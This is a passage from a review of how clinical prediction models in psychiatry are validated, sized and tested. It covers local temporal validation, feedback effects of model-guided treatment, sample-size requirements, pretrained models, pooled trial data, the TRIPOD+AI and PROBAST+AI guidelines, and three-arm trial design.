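Chekroud and colleagues propose that a large mental health care system fit a model to its own patients, test it on patients who arrive later, and use it only there. Staff, questionnaires and treatments would be much the same as in the data used to fit the model, and the test on later patients would reveal changes over time. The updated Epic sepsis model, which each health system retrains on its own records, is evidence that this can work.

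Chekroud and colleagues call the approach "limited but pragmatic", because a model that passes may still fail in a different population. It also suits only systems with many patients. A clinic with 20 new patients a month would need 15 months to collect the 295 in the example above, and its practice might have changed by then.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues go further in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, arguing that no test can settle whether a model works because conditions keep changing. They want researchers to test promising models at many centres, measure how much the results vary, and keep monitoring and updating the models in use. Chekroud's proposal fits this view if testing continues after the first success, since a single test on later patients would show only that the model worked in that place and year.

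Ploddi and colleagues point out that a useful model can reduce its own accuracy by changing treatment. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of relapse for a group of patients, and their doctors respond with extra care that halves the risk. The model now appears to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates it to 20%, doctors may withdraw the extra care, and relapses will return to 40%. Monitoring therefore has to record how doctors responded to each prediction.

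External validation studies also have to be large enough to give reliable answers, and Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many are too small. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues found that the existing sample-size formulas for estimating an AUC precisely in such studies also suit tree-based models, so flexible algorithms seem to need extra patients for fitting rather than for testing.

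### Large pretrained models

Fitting a small classifier on top of a pretrained model takes fewer labelled patients than training a network from scratch. This helps when patients are scarce, but the tests of pathology models showed that it does not reliably remove traces of which hospital made the images.

The classifier trained on a pretrained network's output can also overfit. The network may describe each image with a thousand numbers, all of which become predictors. Even with a strong signal ($R^2$ of 0.5), the formula for ordinary regression would give a required sample of about 12,000 patients. Penalties reduce this requirement, but the problem is the same as with 217 clinical predictors. A fair test of pretraining as a remedy would fit a pretrained model and an ordinary one to the same patients and compare how much accuracy each loses at the same outside hospitals. For schizophrenia,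 a network pretrained on tissue slides would not help a model that uses symptom ratings.

### Access to trial records

Pooling depends on companies and universities sharing patient records. The 21 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues obtained from YODA include 6,142 patients with a final rating, enough for about 78 predictors by the formula above. YODA now works with Vivli, another archive of trial data, so researchers could add trials of aripiprazole, lurasidone and olanzapine. They could then also test whether predictions carry over to other companies' drugs.

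Researchers analyse YODA's records on its remote computers, which protects patients' privacy but limits software and processing power. Hieronymus and colleagues wanted to test whether their choice of 33 predictors mattered by comparing them with randomly chosen sets, but this would have taken too much computation. Vivli lets researchers buy extra capacity, and a US National Institute of Mental Health repository lets them download data. Limited processing power will become a bigger problem as pooled datasets grow and algorithms become more flexible.

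### Reporting and appraisal guidelines

The TRIPOD+AI reporting standard and PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update of the PROBAST checklist, make a model's weaknesses easier to find, though neither directly improves the model. Researchers following TRIPOD+AI should justify their number of patients, according to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*.

Guidelines that ask for better reporting have not been enough so far. The original TRIPOD checklist of 2015 already asked how researchers chose their number of patients, but five years later only 8% of the papers that Dhiman and colleagues examined gave a justification. *Prediction models for longitudinal trajectories of depression and anxiety*, a systematic review, found no justification in any of its studies. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models*, a review of models that predict children's height or weight,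 found both calibration and discrimination results for 16% of the models. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated 64 of 84 studies at high risk of bias in how they developed their models. Many of these studies probably predate the new guidelines, so the figures are better evidence of the habits that need to change than of the guidelines' effect.

The tools also have gaps. Hieronymus and colleagues criticise the original PROBAST for overlooking studies that use many predictors and report scores from the training sample. The sepsis review uses PROBAST+AI but still sets a minimum of ten patients with the outcome per predictor. The required number ranges from 9 to 26 in Riley and colleagues' examples, so a study can meet that minimum and still be much too small.

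### Randomised trials of model-guided care

Even a model that stays accurate in new studies needs a randomised trial to show that it improves care. Randomising whole clinics is often better than randomising individual patients, because a doctor who has seen the model's predictions for some patients may treat the others differently.

A trial's comparison group matters as much as its size. Suppose 26% of patients reach remission on the usual drug, and an alternative with worse side effects would raise every patient's chance by ten percentage points. A model that correctly classifies 65% of remitters and 65% of non-remitters, similar to the best remission models so far, would predict that 57% of patients will not reach remission on the usual drug. Giving those patients the alternative would raise the overall remission rate from 26% to about 32%. A trial would need roughly 1,000 patients per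 group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if it randomized whole clinics rather than individual patients.

But giving the alternative to a random 57% of patients would produce the same rise, because everyone benefits equally. The two-group trial would show that the alternative works, but the benefit would be wrongly attributed to the model. To test the model itself, the trial needs a third group in which a random 57% of patients receive the alternative.
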